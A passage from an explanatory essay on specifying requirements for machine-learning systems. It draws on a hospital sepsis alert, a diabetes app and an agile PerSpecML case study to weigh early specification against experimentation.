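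The senior doctor responsible for the alert could then approve this version: "The alert and the triage screen together shall identify at least 50% of patients with sepsis, the alert before onset and the triage screen within an hour of arrival. At least 10% of the patients the alert flags shall have sepsis, and it shall flag no more than 51 patients a day on average." The requirement now applies to both the staff and the software, so the supplier can't meet it alone.

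With this solution, triage nurses will need more time and will raise false alarms of their own, and the hospital has to measure both before it commits. Even if the solution works, the hospital could miss up to 80 of the 160 patients. The doctor should record that number beside the requirement, and patients' representatives should see it before anyone signs.

### Does so much specification slow a team down?

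Many developers would object that a team learns what a model can do by building one, and that weeks of writing requirements only delay this. The diabetes app's development supports this objection. Its team planned to include pictures in the reminders, then found that the model could handle only text. The team also planned to take users' moods into account, but dropped the idea because it would have required too many messages. A detailed specification of either feature would have been wasted work.

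The best evidence on this question comes from *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, which describes a six-month project at a Brazilian cybersecurity company. The team used PerSpecML to specify tools for detecting online fraud. Several members found the method long and demanding, and two junior developers had trouble learning and applying the overall approach. The specification also risked becoming a "dead document" because the team returned to it less often than planned.

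The project also shows how a team can combine specification with experiments. The team spent only two weeks on the first specification, which consisted of a list of tasks and a check of whether the data and candidate models were good enough. It then built a stand-in for the model, a program that returned answers in the agreed format, so the software developers could work while the data scientists experimented. The team then released the model in stages, each with its own measures and pass marks. The first usable version detected scam messages better than the company's existing tool.

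Writing requirements down early helped in at least one case. A data scientist reported that reviewing the user-experience concerns showed that response time mattered as much as accuracy, which ruled out some models from the start. No second team did the same work without the method, so nobody knows whether it saved time overall. Estimating how long the machine-learning work would take remained as hard as before.

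A hospital could also use a stand-in before it has a sepsis model. It could send nurses practice alerts based on an ordinary screening score and measure how many they answer within 30 minutes. If they answer only 60% in time, the hospital has found a staffing problem that no model would fix, and it can change the requirement or the rota. Testing a simple model on last year's records could similarly show how many patients would have no valid score.

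Before the final test, the hospital should still settle the outcome query and the test's rules, but it can treat most of the other numbers as provisional until then. It also has less freedom than the cybersecurity company to release an early version and improve it in use, because a weak sepsis alert can take nurses away from sicker patients, while a weak scam filter may still be better than none. The early versions of the alert should therefore run silently.
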